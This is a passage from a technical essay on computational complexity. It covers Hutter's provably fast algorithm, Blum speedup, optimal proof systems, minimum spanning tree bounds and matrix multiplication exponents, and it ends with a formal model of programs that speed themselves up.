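| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 5 × 10³³² | 2 × 10³⁰²⁰ |

A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* dismisses constants above 2⁵⁰⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, as meaningless in this universe. Assuming a proof of 1,000 bits is also optimistic, since that is only 125 bytes and the last line has to contain the texts of p, t and p\*. A long program therefore can't have a short proof.

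However, c is only an upper limit, and not every run incurs that much delay. If p\* is a program that halts before B has computed any bound, M outputs its answer within five times p\*'s running time. M is therefore likely to behave like a slower copy of the program we gave it on inputs of practical size.

If we evaluate the function many times, A can continue where it stopped, because the proofs don't depend on x. Most of c then arises only once. Hutter also hopes that a good theorem prover could replace the search through all proofs. More speculatively, he mentions "holographic" proofs, which in some circumstances are exponentially faster to check and might reduce the constants to their logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of 10³⁰⁹ is about 1,026.

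Ray Solomonoff had proposed another way to reduce the constant in Levin search in 1985. A machine that has already solved related problems can store the solutions and build new programs out of references to them. If a 1,000-bit program can be written as five references of 10 bits each, its share of the search time rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁵⁰.

### Chedid's variant

In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims a bound without the large constants. His algorithm works in rounds with t = 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each round it writes out proofs of up to log₂ t bits, spends some time computing the time bounds they contain, and runs the program with the lowest bound for up to t steps. He claims that the total time is O(L²) · t_p(x), where t_p(x) is the time bound for the program and L is the length of the proof that supplies it.

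The analysis doesn't establish this bound. Suppose the shortest usable proof has 1,000 bits, and the program it supplies takes 10 steps on x. The claimed bound is then about 10⁷ steps, times a constant that is supposed to be independent of the proof. But the algorithm doesn't check 1,000-bit proofs until t reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹. Chedid's derivation assumes that the algorithm stops in a round where t is at most t_p(x), so it leaves out the wait for the proof and for the time bound, which M's constants c and d account for.

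On very long inputs t_p(x) may exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but a second problem remains. Chedid adds up the time needed to check all proofs of up to log₂ t bits as if each were as long as the successful one. Most of them are about log₂ t bits long, so on his own estimate of checking time, the factor should be about (log₂ t)², not L². At t = 2^10,000 this is 10⁸, a hundred times the claimed factor for a 1,000-bit proof, and it grows with t. Hutter's bound, whose factor stays at 5, is therefore still the one to use.

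### When the time bound is slow to compute

The term d · time_t(x) is negligible on long inputs if the time bound is a simple formula. For a bound such as n³, computing t(x) takes so much less time than running p that this holds even with a factor of 6 × 10⁶¹.

But some programs have no bound that is both easy to compute and close to their actual running time. Hutter cites programs for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Such a program may solve most inputs quickly but take exponential time on others, with no simple way to tell the two kinds apart.

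We can still give the program an exact bound, namely its own running time. The program t then runs p on x, counts the steps and outputs their number. Since this takes as long as p does, time_t(x) is about time_p(x), and the bound for M becomes

time_M(x) ≤ (5 + d) · time_p(x) + c.

To compute t(x), B in effect has to run p to the end, and it gets only a tiny share of the time to do so. M's guarantee for such programs therefore has a huge multiplicative constant, as universal search's does, although M still doesn't have to check answers.

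Suppose p takes 10⁶ steps on some input of length 1,000, and the only simple bound we can prove is 2ⁿ. With this bound, the first term of M's guarantee is 5 · 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁰¹ steps. With p's own running time as the bound and d = 6 × 10⁶¹, the guarantee is about 6 × 10⁶⁷ steps. In each case, c must be added. Both guarantees hold because both pairs are on the list.

Hutter argues that requiring a proof is often no real restriction, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works, and often prove a good time bound too. He says the same of numerical methods that guarantee a given precision within a known time. The theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

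### One algorithm for a whole sequence of exponents

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. Let p\* be the standard method, which takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, and let its time bound be 2n³. Strassen's method takes at most a constant times n^2.81, and computing this bound takes only about (log n)² steps. So M also multiplies matrices in time proportional to n^2.81, although we gave it only the standard method. Unlike universal search with Freivalds' check, M makes no random choices and has no chance of error.

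This would be pointless if Strassen's method were the best, since we could use it directly. The theorem is more informative about programs that nobody has found yet. If there were a program that took a constant times n² · log n operations and had the required proof, M would already match it up to a factor of 5 on large matrices. Because c is 10³⁰⁹, "large" here means n well above 10¹⁰⁰.

Sheffield applies M to matrix multiplication. Suppose that for every ε > 0 some program multiplies matrices in time O(n^(2 + ε)), and that all these programs and their time bounds have proofs. Then M runs in time n^(2 + o(1)), meaning that its exponent tends to 2 as n grows, even if each of the other programs has an exponent strictly above 2. Because 5 · t(x) has the same exponent as t(x), M's exponent is at most 2 + ε for every ε. M achieves this by using better and better programs as n grows.

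When Sheffield wrote this in 2023, many people conjectured that such programs existed. OpenAI's 2026 results put the exponent for arithmetic operations at 9/4 instead, but the argument doesn't depend on the exponent being 2. If the formal system can prove that the programs with exponents 9/4 + ε are correct, M multiplies matrices in n^(9/4 + o(1)) operations.

### How Blum's function escapes

M can be applied to any computable function, including those that have no near-optimal program. One example is the version of Blum's function f for running time, where for every program there is another that takes only about the square root of its time. If p\* computes f directly from the definition, then M also computes f. By Blum's theorem, some program j, with a table for enough of the first programs on the list, therefore takes only about the square root of M's time.

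If the formal system proved j equivalent to p\*, M's guarantee would apply to j, and M would take at most (5 + d) · time_j(x) + c steps. But M takes at least about time_j(x)² steps on almost all inputs, which eventually exceeds that bound. So the system can't prove that j is equivalent to p\*.

The reason, Sheffield (2023) explains in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, is that we can't verify the table. Entries that record a cancellation always have proofs, but entries stating that a program is never cancelled may not. If all the entries of this second kind in j's table had proofs, the system could combine them into a proof that j computes f. At least one must therefore be true but unprovable.

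We can even write a program whose entry has no proof. On input n, program e checks the first n proofs of the formal system for a contradiction. If it finds one, it outputs 0 and stops; otherwise it runs forever. If the system is consistent, e never halts, so the construction never cancels it. If the system were inconsistent, e would halt quickly on all sufficiently large inputs, and the construction would eventually cancel it. A proof of the entry "program e: never cancelled" would therefore also prove that the system is consistent.

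Every table that extends as far as program e contains this entry, so the system can't prove any of those tables correct. Beyond some point, then, the system can't prove any of the faster programs for f correct, so M can't use them.

A stronger system has the same limitation. If we add the axiom that the old system is consistent, the entry for e has a proof, but applying the same construction to the new system gives another program whose entry has no proof there.

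### Correct programs that have no proof

Even easy functions have programs that compute them but can't be proved to do so. For example, a program might output 0 if n encodes a proof of a contradiction in the formal system, and 2n otherwise. If the system is consistent, the program doubles every number, but the system can't prove that it does.

Chen, Flum and Müller, in *Consistency and Optimality* (2011), prove that this happens for every decidable yes-or-no problem, whatever formal system we choose, as long as the system is sound and a program can list its theorems. Let A be a program that solves the problem. For any Turing machine Z, started on a blank tape, they define two more programs:

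- The first gives A's answer on x, unless x is the code of a complete run of Z that halts. In that case it gives the opposite answer.
- The second searches for a halting run of Z, and gives A's answer only after it has found one.

The first program is correct exactly when Z never halts, and the second exactly when Z halts. A sound system that proved every correct program correct would prove exactly one of them correct for each Z, and we could solve the halting problem by waiting for that proof.

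For the doubling function, the missing proof is harmless, because a program that just doubles n is as fast and easy to prove correct. A missing proof matters only if no provably correct program is as fast. Chen and colleagues count one program as being as fast as another if its running time is at most a polynomial in the other's running time and the length of the input. They show that a problem has an optimal program, in this sense, exactly when there is a sound formal system, with theorems that a program can list, such that for every program that solves the problem, the system proves correct some program that is as fast.

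Chen and colleagues also give an example where the restriction to provable programs matters. Jochen Messner had shown that some problem solvable in exponential time has no optimal program. Assuming ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent, they construct a program for a problem of this kind that is as fast as every program ZFC proves correct. Another correct program is much faster on infinitely many inputs, but ZFC doesn't prove that one correct.

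### Fast and short at the same time

For Blum's f, faster programs have larger tables, and for Helm and Young's functions the increase in length can outgrow every computable function. Hutter shows that faster programs don't need this extra length if we consider only programs whose correctness and time bounds can be proved.

Let p′ be the shortest program provably equivalent to p\*, and suppose we build a new program from p′ in the same way that M is built from p\*. The new program contains p′ and a fixed amount of text for the proof checker and the three processes. If p′ has 500 bits and the rest takes 10,000, the total is 10,500 bits. The new program satisfies the same kind of bound as M, with different constants, even against a provable program a million bits long. It can be short because it searches for the long program instead of containing it. Hutter concludes that, in this sense, the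 fastest program for a function is also among the shortest.

There is no general way to be sure that we have found p′. We can go through the proofs and keep the shortest equivalent program found so far, but a shorter one might still turn up.

### Why the system cannot prove M correct

In *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), an earlier version of the paper, Hutter stated that this short, fast program was provably equivalent to p\*. In the 2002 version, he omitted the word "provably" and credited Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out that neither this program nor M itself is provably equivalent to p\* in the system that M uses.

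An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a program which immediately outputs 0 is equivalent to p\*. M would then put this program on its list and might output its answer. So we can rely on M only if the system is consistent, and according to van Emde Boas, a formal proof that M is correct would prove this consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof within the system, though the argument that M is correct is still a good one.

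The remark needs some care, because an inconsistent system also "proves" that p\* itself takes only one step, so M might happen to select p\* and give right answers after all. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering speed and correctness together. They take a decidable problem that no program solves in polynomial time, and a formal system T that includes certain true statements of arithmetic. From T they construct an algorithm that runs all the programs T proves correct, each alongside a program A already known to solve the problem.

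T can prove that this algorithm is as fast as every program that T proves correct. To prove that its answers are right, T needs the additional axiom that T is consistent. No other algorithm avoids this need. Suppose an extension of T proves that a particular algorithm solves the problem and is as fast as every program T proves correct. If T were inconsistent, it would prove correct a program that answers yes to everything in one step. An algorithm as fast as that would run in polynomial time and so couldn't solve the problem. This argument can be formalized in the extension, so the extension proves that T is consistent.

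Sheffield considers the point unimportant in practice, since nobody would knowingly use an inconsistent system. But it does affect how we describe M, which is as fast as the provably correct programs, up to its constants, but isn't one of them. Its search through proofs therefore couldn't find M itself.

If p\* is a program that halts on every input, M needs a consistent proof system but not necessarily a sound one. Suppose a consistent system proves that p and p\* always agree, but on some input p outputs 3 and p\* outputs 5. Both runs are finite, so the system can verify them step by step and prove that p and p\* disagree, which would make it inconsistent. Similarly, if t(x) is 1,000 and p is still running after 1,000 steps, the system can prove that the time bound is wrong. M would therefore work with ZF plus the false axiom that a search for contradictions in ZF eventually halts, as long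 as ZF is consistent. If p\* is only a specification, there may be no finite run that exposes a wrong answer, so M needs a system that is sound for statements about which programs meet the specification.

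## Judging the claims made for real problems

To judge a claim that an algorithm is the fastest for a practical problem, we need to know which problem the claim covers, how speed is measured, how far from optimal an algorithm can be and still count as fastest, and which other algorithms are included in the comparison. Sorting is the simplest case because the best lower bound is close to what the best algorithms achieve.

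### Sorting by comparisons

Any method that sorts by comparing items can be drawn as a tree. Each branching point is a comparison, and each leaf is an order that the method outputs. A list of n different items can be in n! orders, so the tree needs at least n! leaves. But a tree with at most k comparisons on any path has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so some list requires at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For example, three items can be in 6 orders. With two comparisons, we can distinguish at most 4 of them, so we need three.

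Merge sort never exceeds this bound by more than about 0.53 comparisons per item. Since the bound grows faster than n, the gap shrinks as a percentage of it, from about 5 percent for 1,000 items to 2.5 percent for a million.

The claim that merge sort needs the fewest comparisons in the worst case is false if taken exactly. Merge sort needs up to 8 comparisons for five items, while a method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 7. The theoretical lower bound is not always achievable either. For 12 items it is 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that every method needs at least 30 on some list. For lists of 1,000 items or more, merge sort's worst case is at most a tenth above that of any other method that sorts by comparisons.

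### Minimum spanning trees

In a network whose connections have weights, a minimum spanning tree is the set of connections that links all the points with the smallest total weight. An example is the cheapest set of cables that joins a group of towns. Suppose the network has n points and m connections, and that algorithms learn about the weights only by comparing them.

In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2002), Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran proved that their algorithm was optimal up to a constant factor, although they didn't know how long it took. It works as follows:

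1. For every network with at most about log log log n points, find the best possible tree of comparisons by trying all of them.
2. Divide the given network into pieces of that size, setting some connections aside, and use the stored trees to solve each piece.
3. Shrink the solved pieces to single points. A known method can solve the resulting network in linear time, meaning time proportional to m.
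4. Keep only the connections chosen in steps 2 and 3 and those set aside. Twice, join every point to its neighbour along its cheapest connection and shrink the result.
5. Repeat the process on what is left, which has at most half as many connections as the original network.

Trying every tree of comparisons is affordable because the pieces are tiny. Even if n were 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, they would have at most 4 points.

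The stored trees make as few comparisons as possible on each piece. Any algorithm for the whole network has to solve networks in which the pieces don't affect one another, so it needs at least as many comparisons as the stored trees make in total. All the other steps take linear time. Zadeh (2026) explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* that every algorithm also needs at least m/2 comparisons on some networks with m connections. If every connection lies on a loop, one that the algorithm never compares could be the lightest, and so belong to the tree, or the heaviest, and so not belong. The algorithm therefore has to compare every connection, and each comparison involves only two.

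The running time is therefore within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of comparisons, whatever that number is. In 2002, researchers knew only that this number was at least proportional to m and at most proportional to m · α(m, n), where α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network we could ever store.

Universal search gives a guarantee similar to Pettie and Ramachandran's, because a program can check a proposed minimum spanning tree in linear time. But the constant factor for universal search depends on which program it is compared with, while theirs is the same for every program.

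*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) proved that a number of comparisons proportional to m is always enough, so Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm has always run in linear time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that an AI model generated the main ideas of the new proof.

The constant factor is still unknown. The first explicit upper bound after this result was 944m comparisons, which Zadeh reduced to 5.824m. He also proved that some networks require more than 1.641m. Counting the possible outputs, as we did for sorting, can't give a lower bound above m, because m connections have only 2ᵐ subsets.

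Zadeh's method also counts the comparisons that an algorithm needs to reach each output. He illustrates it with six points that are all connected to one another, which makes 15 connections:

- Divide the points into two groups of three. Give the three connections within one group the lowest weights, the three within the other group the next lowest, and the nine between the groups the highest.
- The minimum spanning tree leaves out the heaviest connection in each group and includes the lightest of the nine. To find these, an algorithm needs 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 comparisons whose results it can't predict, even if it knows the groups. The tree of comparisons therefore has at least 2¹² = 4,096 leaves for each division.
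- There are 10 ways to divide the points, and the spanning tree reveals which one we used. The leaves for different divisions are therefore different, and there are at least 40,960 of them.

Since 15 comparisons lead to at most 32,768 leaves, some weights require at least 16 comparisons. The six points have 1,296 possible spanning trees, so counting outputs alone gives a lower bound of only 11.

Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm is the fastest, up to a constant factor, among methods that compare weights, and we now know its running time. If we count only comparisons, no method can improve on Zadeh's worst case by more than a factor of 3.55 on large networks.

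### Identities for multiplying matrices

Strassen's identity multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If an identity multiplies two k × k matrices with t multiplications, we can apply it recursively to blocks of larger matrices, and the exponent of the running time is log t / log k.

| Identity | Size of matrices | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 × 2 | 8 | 3 |
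| Strassen (1969) | 2 × 2 | 7 | 2.807 |
| Pan (1978) | 70 × 70 | 143,640 | 2.795 |

In 1982 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved that for every such identity there is another with a smaller exponent. Monroe's remark that no identity is best is based on this result.

OpenAI's results put the limit of the matrix multiplication exponents at 9/4. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best earlier upper bound was just above 2.37. The October result covered only complex numbers, and the November one covers every number system.

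Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem implies that no single identity reaches this limit. An identity for 16 × 16 matrices with 512 multiplications would have an exponent of exactly 9/4, because 16^(9/4) = 512. The theorem would then give another identity with a smaller exponent, but OpenAI's lower bound rules that out. So every identity for 16 × 16 matrices needs at least 513 multiplications.

This endless sequence of improvements differs from Blum speedup because it approaches a limit. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.807 is only about 2,200 times n^2.25, so, ignoring constants, all the identities after Strassen's can together save only about that factor. Blum's theorem with r(t) = t² would instead require a program that takes about n^1.4 steps, which is too few to write down the n² entries of the result.

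The theorem also covers only programs that use one fixed identity. A program can switch to better identities as n grows, which is how Hutter's algorithm can approach the limiting exponent. Universal search with Freivalds' check runs within a constant factor of the time of every program for the problem. The lack of a best identity therefore doesn't rule out a near-optimal program.

### Optimal proof systems for tautologies

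A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. For example, "p or not p" is a tautology, but "p or q" is not. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes it true, so a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation isn't satisfiable.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" has a proof of this kind. Recognizing tautologies is in coNP because an assignment that makes a formula false proves that it isn't a tautology.

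Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow define a proof system for tautologies as a polynomial-time function h whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. If h(w) = F, then w is an h-proof of F. Truth tables form a proof system, but the table for a formula with 30 variables has more than a billion rows.

*Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (Egidy and Glaßer, 2024) explains two notions of a best proof system that Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák introduced in 1989. A proof system P is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. P is p-optimal if, for every other system Q, some program translates proofs in Q into proofs in P in polynomial time.

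Krajíček and Pudlák proved that tautologies have a p-optimal proof system exactly when they have an optimal accepting program. An accepting program answers "yes" on every tautology and on no other formula, and it may run forever on formulas that are not tautologies. It is optimal if, on tautologies, it is at most polynomially slower than every other accepting program.

Suppose first that h is a p-optimal proof system. Universal search can look for an h-proof of a given formula, using h as the checker. Let M be any accepting program. The complete record of M's run on a tautology is a proof of that tautology, because we can check the record step by step. These records form a proof system, so some program translates them into h-proofs in polynomial time. One of the programs that universal search tries will run M and then translate its record, so universal search is at most polynomially slower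 than M.

Conversely, suppose that A is an optimal accepting program. For any proof system g and any n, we can write a tautology stating that no g-proof of length up to n proves a false formula. For a fixed g, some program accepts all these tautologies in polynomial time, because it only has to recognize their form. A must then accept them in polynomial time too. We can now define a new proof system in which a proof of F consists of three parts:

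- the text of a program for some proof system g
- a g-proof of F
- the record of A accepting the tautology about g for proofs of that length

The new system can use every other system's proofs at polynomial extra cost, so it is p-optimal.

No p-optimal proof system exists if and only if the programs that accept exactly the tautologies have superpolynomial speedup. This means that for every such program there is another that is never more than polynomially slower on tautologies, and that no polynomial in the formula's length and the new program's running time bounds the old program's running time on them. This speedup is weaker than Blum's because the new program is guaranteed to be faster on infinitely many inputs, but not on almost all.

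### Monroe's hard-coding argument

Monroe relates this kind of speedup to the halting problem. His argument uses nondeterministic machines, which may have several possible next steps and accept an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. An algorithm for the problem he considers is given such a machine N, an input x and a number t written as t ones, and must accept if N has no way of accepting x within t steps. Every problem in coNP, including the recognition of tautologies, translates into this one in polynomial time.

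We know that no program accepts exactly the pairs (N, x) for which N never accepts x. Any program that accepts only such pairs misses at least one, and we can improve it by adding that pair to its text. Monroe considers a version of this fact with a time limit:

For every program M that accepts exactly the right triples (N, x, t), there is a pair (N′, x′) such that N′ never accepts x′, but M's running time on (N′, x′, t) exceeds every polynomial in t.

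If this condition holds, every M has a superpolynomial speedup. A new program M′ stores the pair (N′, x′). If its input begins with this pair, it accepts immediately, which is correct for every t. On all other inputs it runs M. If M took 2ᵗ steps on inputs that begin with the pair, it would need about 10³⁰ steps at t = 100, while M′ would only have to compare the beginning of the input with the stored pair. But M′ is also a program for the problem, so by the condition it is slow on some other pair, and we can keep adding pairs without ever obtaining an optimal program.

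Hartmanis's example with strings that begin with y# works similarly, but there we can tell from the old program's text which inputs to store. Nobody knows how to find Monroe's pair, or whether such a pair always exists.

Monroe also proves the converse. If the condition fails, some program M\* takes only polynomial time on every fixed pair of this kind. We can then build an optimal program that runs many candidate programs at once. When a candidate accepts, we use M\* to check whether a nondeterministic search for that candidate's mistakes could succeed within a certain number of steps. The search never succeeds for a correct candidate, so M\* confirms that it fails in polynomial time. The combined program is therefore at most polynomially slower than every correct candidate.

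A proof of such speedup would imply P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, coNP would equal P too, and some program would solve Monroe's problem in polynomial time, so no other program could be superpolynomially faster. Similarly, if NP equalled coNP, some proof system would have polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies and would therefore be optimal. Proving that no optimal proof system exists would show that NP ≠ coNP.

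Both inequalities are still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson says researchers had considered this analogue a warm-up for the original problem since the late 1970s. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether tautologies have speedup, because we don't know whether P ≠ NP implies Monroe's condition.

### Finding an assignment and accepting a formula

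Universal search is optimal at finding satisfying assignments, up to a constant factor and the time needed to check them. This doesn't make it optimal at accepting satisfiable formulas, because a program may be able to tell that a formula is satisfiable without finding an assignment.

We can encode the statement that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051 as a formula about their binary digits. The formula is satisfiable exactly when 8,051 is not prime. By a theorem of Fermat, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave the remainder 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime and the formula is satisfiable, but this calculation doesn't reveal the factors 83 and 97. Since 2002 we have had a polynomial-time test of primality that works for every number, but no published method finds the factors of every number in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

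A program that accepted every satisfiable formula in polynomial time would let us find satisfying assignments too. We could set one variable to true, check whether the formula was still satisfiable, change the variable to false if it wasn't, and repeat for the next variable. This may not work for a program that is fast only on formulas of a special form, because fixing a variable can produce a formula that no longer has that form. For example, a test for primes can decide whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself, but once we fix a digit of one factor, we need to know whether 8,051 has such a factor with that digit, which the test can't decide.

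Satisfiable formulas have an optimal proof system, because a satisfying assignment is never longer than the formula. We don't know whether they have a p-optimal one, which would require a way to turn every other kind of proof into a satisfying assignment in polynomial time. Zenon Sadowski proved that a p-optimal system exists exactly when satisfiable formulas have an optimal accepting program. Monroe reports that Johannes Köbler and Jochen Messner argue that accepting satisfiable formulas probably has superpolynomial speedup.

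Universal search is therefore optimal for satisfiability if the problem is to find an assignment, but its optimality is unproved if the problem is only to answer "yes". Claims about the running time also should not rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability requires exponential time even for formulas of a simple form, because OpenAI announced a result against the hypothesis in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ science discoveries in math, computer science and physics* (2026).

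### Recent work on improving proof systems

Every nonempty set in NP has an optimal proof system, but nobody knows of a set outside NP that has one. Messner proved in 1999 that some sets have none, including every set at least as hard as all problems in coNE, the exponential-time counterpart of coNP. The set of tautologies lies between these cases, and recent work helps explain why researchers still don't know whether it has an optimal proof system.

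Much of this work uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer any question about some fixed set in one step. Many proofs in complexity theory remain valid if we give every program the same oracle. Such a proof can't establish a statement that is false for some oracle.

Egidy and Glaßer constructed an oracle relative to which sets outside NP that are decidable in polynomial memory have no optimal proof systems. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) gives an oracle relative to which all sets decidable in polynomial memory have p-optimal proof systems. Relative to both oracles, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that extends NP, is infinite, as is widely conjectured. So even if we assume this conjecture, proofs that remain valid with every oracle can't settle whether tautologies have an optimal proof system.

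If there is no optimal proof system, we can also ask whether a program can improve any given one. A recursive jump operator is a program that takes any proof system for a set and outputs another for the same set, whose proofs are sometimes more than polynomially shorter. Researchers have proposed several candidate operators for proof systems for tautologies, but nobody has proved that any of them works. In 2024 Erfan Khaniki asked whether the nonexistence of an optimal proof system would imply that such an operator exists.

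Egidy (2026) constructed an oracle relative to which tautologies have neither an optimal proof system nor a recursive jump operator. The construction resembles the failed argument in which program e applied a speedup procedure σ to its own text. For each candidate operator J, Egidy defines a proof system W that can apply J to W's own text and then use the proof system that J outputs. If W does this, J's output does not improve on W.

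For σ, the argument failed because e didn't have to compute f. Egidy avoids this by choosing the oracle in stages. He first tries to choose it so that J fails, for example by outputting something that isn't a proof system. If he can't, J's output must be a proof system, and he can safely choose the oracle so that W uses it.

Egidy also shows that the sets Messner proved to have no optimal proof system have recursive jump operators. These are essentially all the sets known to have no optimal system, so in the proved cases we can improve a given proof system mechanically, which we cannot do with programs for Blum's f. For tautologies, both the existence of an improvement and a method for finding it are conjectures.

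Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, identifies specific statements that would be hard to prove if tautologies had no optimal proof system. He adds two axioms to a weak theory of arithmetic. One is that every power of 2 exists, and the other gives the longest run of any k-state Turing machine that halts, which is 47,176,870 steps for k = 5. The statements are the true claims, one for each n, that the resulting theory has no proof of a contradiction in n bits or fewer.

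Monroe allows every sound theory that extends the weak one and has axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time. Tautologies have no optimal proof system exactly when every such theory lacks polynomial-length proofs of these statements for all sufficiently large k. This equivalence narrows where to look for hard tautologies, but Monroe doesn't prove that the statements lack short proofs. We can't yet claim that tautologies have an optimal proof system or that they don't.

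### How common speedable functions are

Calude and colleagues use Baire category to measure how common speedable functions are among all functions that programs compute. For speedups on almost all inputs, they prove only that the speedable functions do not form a very sparse set, which is weaker than proving that no computable sequence of very sparse sets covers them all.

Their proof uses the fact that changing finitely many values of a speedable function leaves it speedable. Any finite list of values therefore begins some speedable function, so the set of speedable functions can't be very sparse. But the same is true of the set of functions computable in polynomial time. Calude and colleagues note that every complexity class, meaning the functions computable within a given bound on almost all inputs, is still small, because a computable sequence of very sparse sets covers it.

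For speedups on infinitely many inputs, they prove the stronger result that no such sequence covers the set. Arbitrarily complex functions must therefore have these speedups, since otherwise all the functions with them would belong to one complexity class. By contrast, the functions speedable in Blum and Marques's sense form a small set, because none of them is defined on every input.

Some writers credit Douglas Bridges's textbook *Computability* (1994) with a much stronger statement, that in the sense of Baire category, almost all computable yes-or-no functions are speedable. Taken literally, this would mean the functions without speedups form a small set.

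For speedups on almost all inputs and a large r, that can't be true. Suppose that a computable sequence of very sparse sets covered all the functions without r-speedups. We could then build a function f in stages:

1. Extend the values chosen so far so that f can't belong to the next very sparse set.
2. Fill in zeros up to an input x so large that all the work so far took fewer than x steps.
3. Run one program on x for x steps. If it gives an answer, choose a different value for f(x). Otherwise choose 0.

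We give every program a turn in step 3 infinitely often, so every program for f takes more than x steps on infinitely many of these inputs. But the program that follows the stages computes f(x) on these inputs in fewer than x³ steps, provided that we introduce long programs late enough. It therefore has no r-speedup for r(m) = m³, although f lies outside all the sets that were supposed to cover such functions.

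The stronger statement could be right only if it concerns speedups on infinitely many inputs or uses "almost all" in a weaker sense. Even for those speedups, Calude and colleagues don't prove that the remaining functions form a small set. Their results also don't automatically apply to yes-or-no functions, which are a very sparse subset of all functions.

### Whether any natural problem has Blum's kind of speedup

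Nobody knows of a natural problem with Blum's kind of speedup. Monroe calls Blum's examples unnatural because Blum constructed them solely to have this property.

Some researchers suspect that for every algorithm that multiplies integers or matrices, there is another that is faster by a factor that grows slowly with the input. Monroe attributes this suspicion partly to the number of algorithms found so far, about 13 for integers and 18 for matrices. But a long series of improvements is weak evidence that the series never ends. The search for faster spanning tree algorithms began in the 1920s and ended with a linear-time algorithm, which no other algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor.

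A fast way to check answers is better evidence that a problem has no speedup by a growing factor, because it makes universal search near-optimal. We can test whether a · b = c by comparing the remainders of both sides after division by a random number, and in 1989 Michael Kaminski showed how to do a randomized check in linear time. So if we accept a small chance of error, integer multiplication, like matrix multiplication, can't have such a speedup.

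Yes-or-no problems can still be candidates for speedup, since checking an answer to one is as hard as solving it. Tautologies are the best-studied example, but the speedup conjectured for them is only on infinitely many inputs, and proving it would require settling P versus NP.

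## Can a program speed itself up without limit?

We need to know what a system computes to judge a claim that it can speed itself up forever. The simplest case is one fixed function f. A self-improver is then a program that prints a list p₁, p₂, p₃, … of correct programs for f, each faster than the one before.

This model covers systems that rewrite their own code, because a fixed program can simulate such a system and print each new version as it appears. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a similar result about which problems a system can solve at all. If the revisions are computable, no later version can solve a problem that no program could solve before, even if the system also revises the part that makes the revisions.

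### The floor under a self-improver

Since the list is computable and every program on it is correct, we can run the programs side by side, as program D did for memory. For running time, let D spend half its time running the self-improver and, once pₖ appears, a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of its time running pₖ on the input. If the self-improver prints pₖ after sₖ steps, and pₖ takes Tₖ(n) steps on input n, then D answers within

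2sₖ + 2ᵏ⁺¹ · Tₖ(n) steps,

assuming that simulating and switching take no time.

For example, if the tenth program appears after a billion steps, D takes at most two billion steps plus 2,048 times as long as the tenth program. The factor is larger for later programs, but it never depends on n. We can write D before the self-improver has printed anything, and on long inputs D is slower than each program the self-improver will ever print by at most that program's constant factor.

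If f has a near-optimal program, improvement beyond the overhead ends once the self-improver has printed it.

If f is speedable, there are always faster programs that the self-improver doesn't find. Suppose, as Blum's theorem allows, that every program for f has an r-speedup with r(m) = m². Then some program j for f takes at most the square root of D's time on almost all inputs. If p₁₀ takes 10¹⁸ steps on a long input, D takes at most about 2 × 10²¹, and j at most about 4.5 × 10¹⁰. The same j beats p₁₁, p₁₂ and every later item on long enough inputs. As in the memory version, the self-improver can't print j, because its list contains no r-speedup of D.

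### An endless chain of slow programs

An endless chain of large speedups is easy to produce and proves little. For example, program u could sort a list of n items with merge sort and then, if n is greater than u, wait until 2^(2^(n − u)) steps have passed. Each program takes only the square root of the previous one's time on almost all list lengths. Without the wait, merge sort takes about n · log₂ n steps, or 86 for a list of 20 items.

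| u | Waiting time at n = 20 | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 |
| 5 | 2^32,768 | 2^32,768 |
| 10 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,024 |
| 15 | 2³² | 4,294,967,296 |
| 17 | 2⁸ | 256 |
| 18 | 2⁴ | about 86 |

After five speedups, the program still takes a number of steps with 9,865 digits. After eighteen, further speedups don't help at this length, but program 18 still takes 2^(2²²) steps on a list of 40 items. Every program in the chain is slower than merge sort on all sufficiently long lists.

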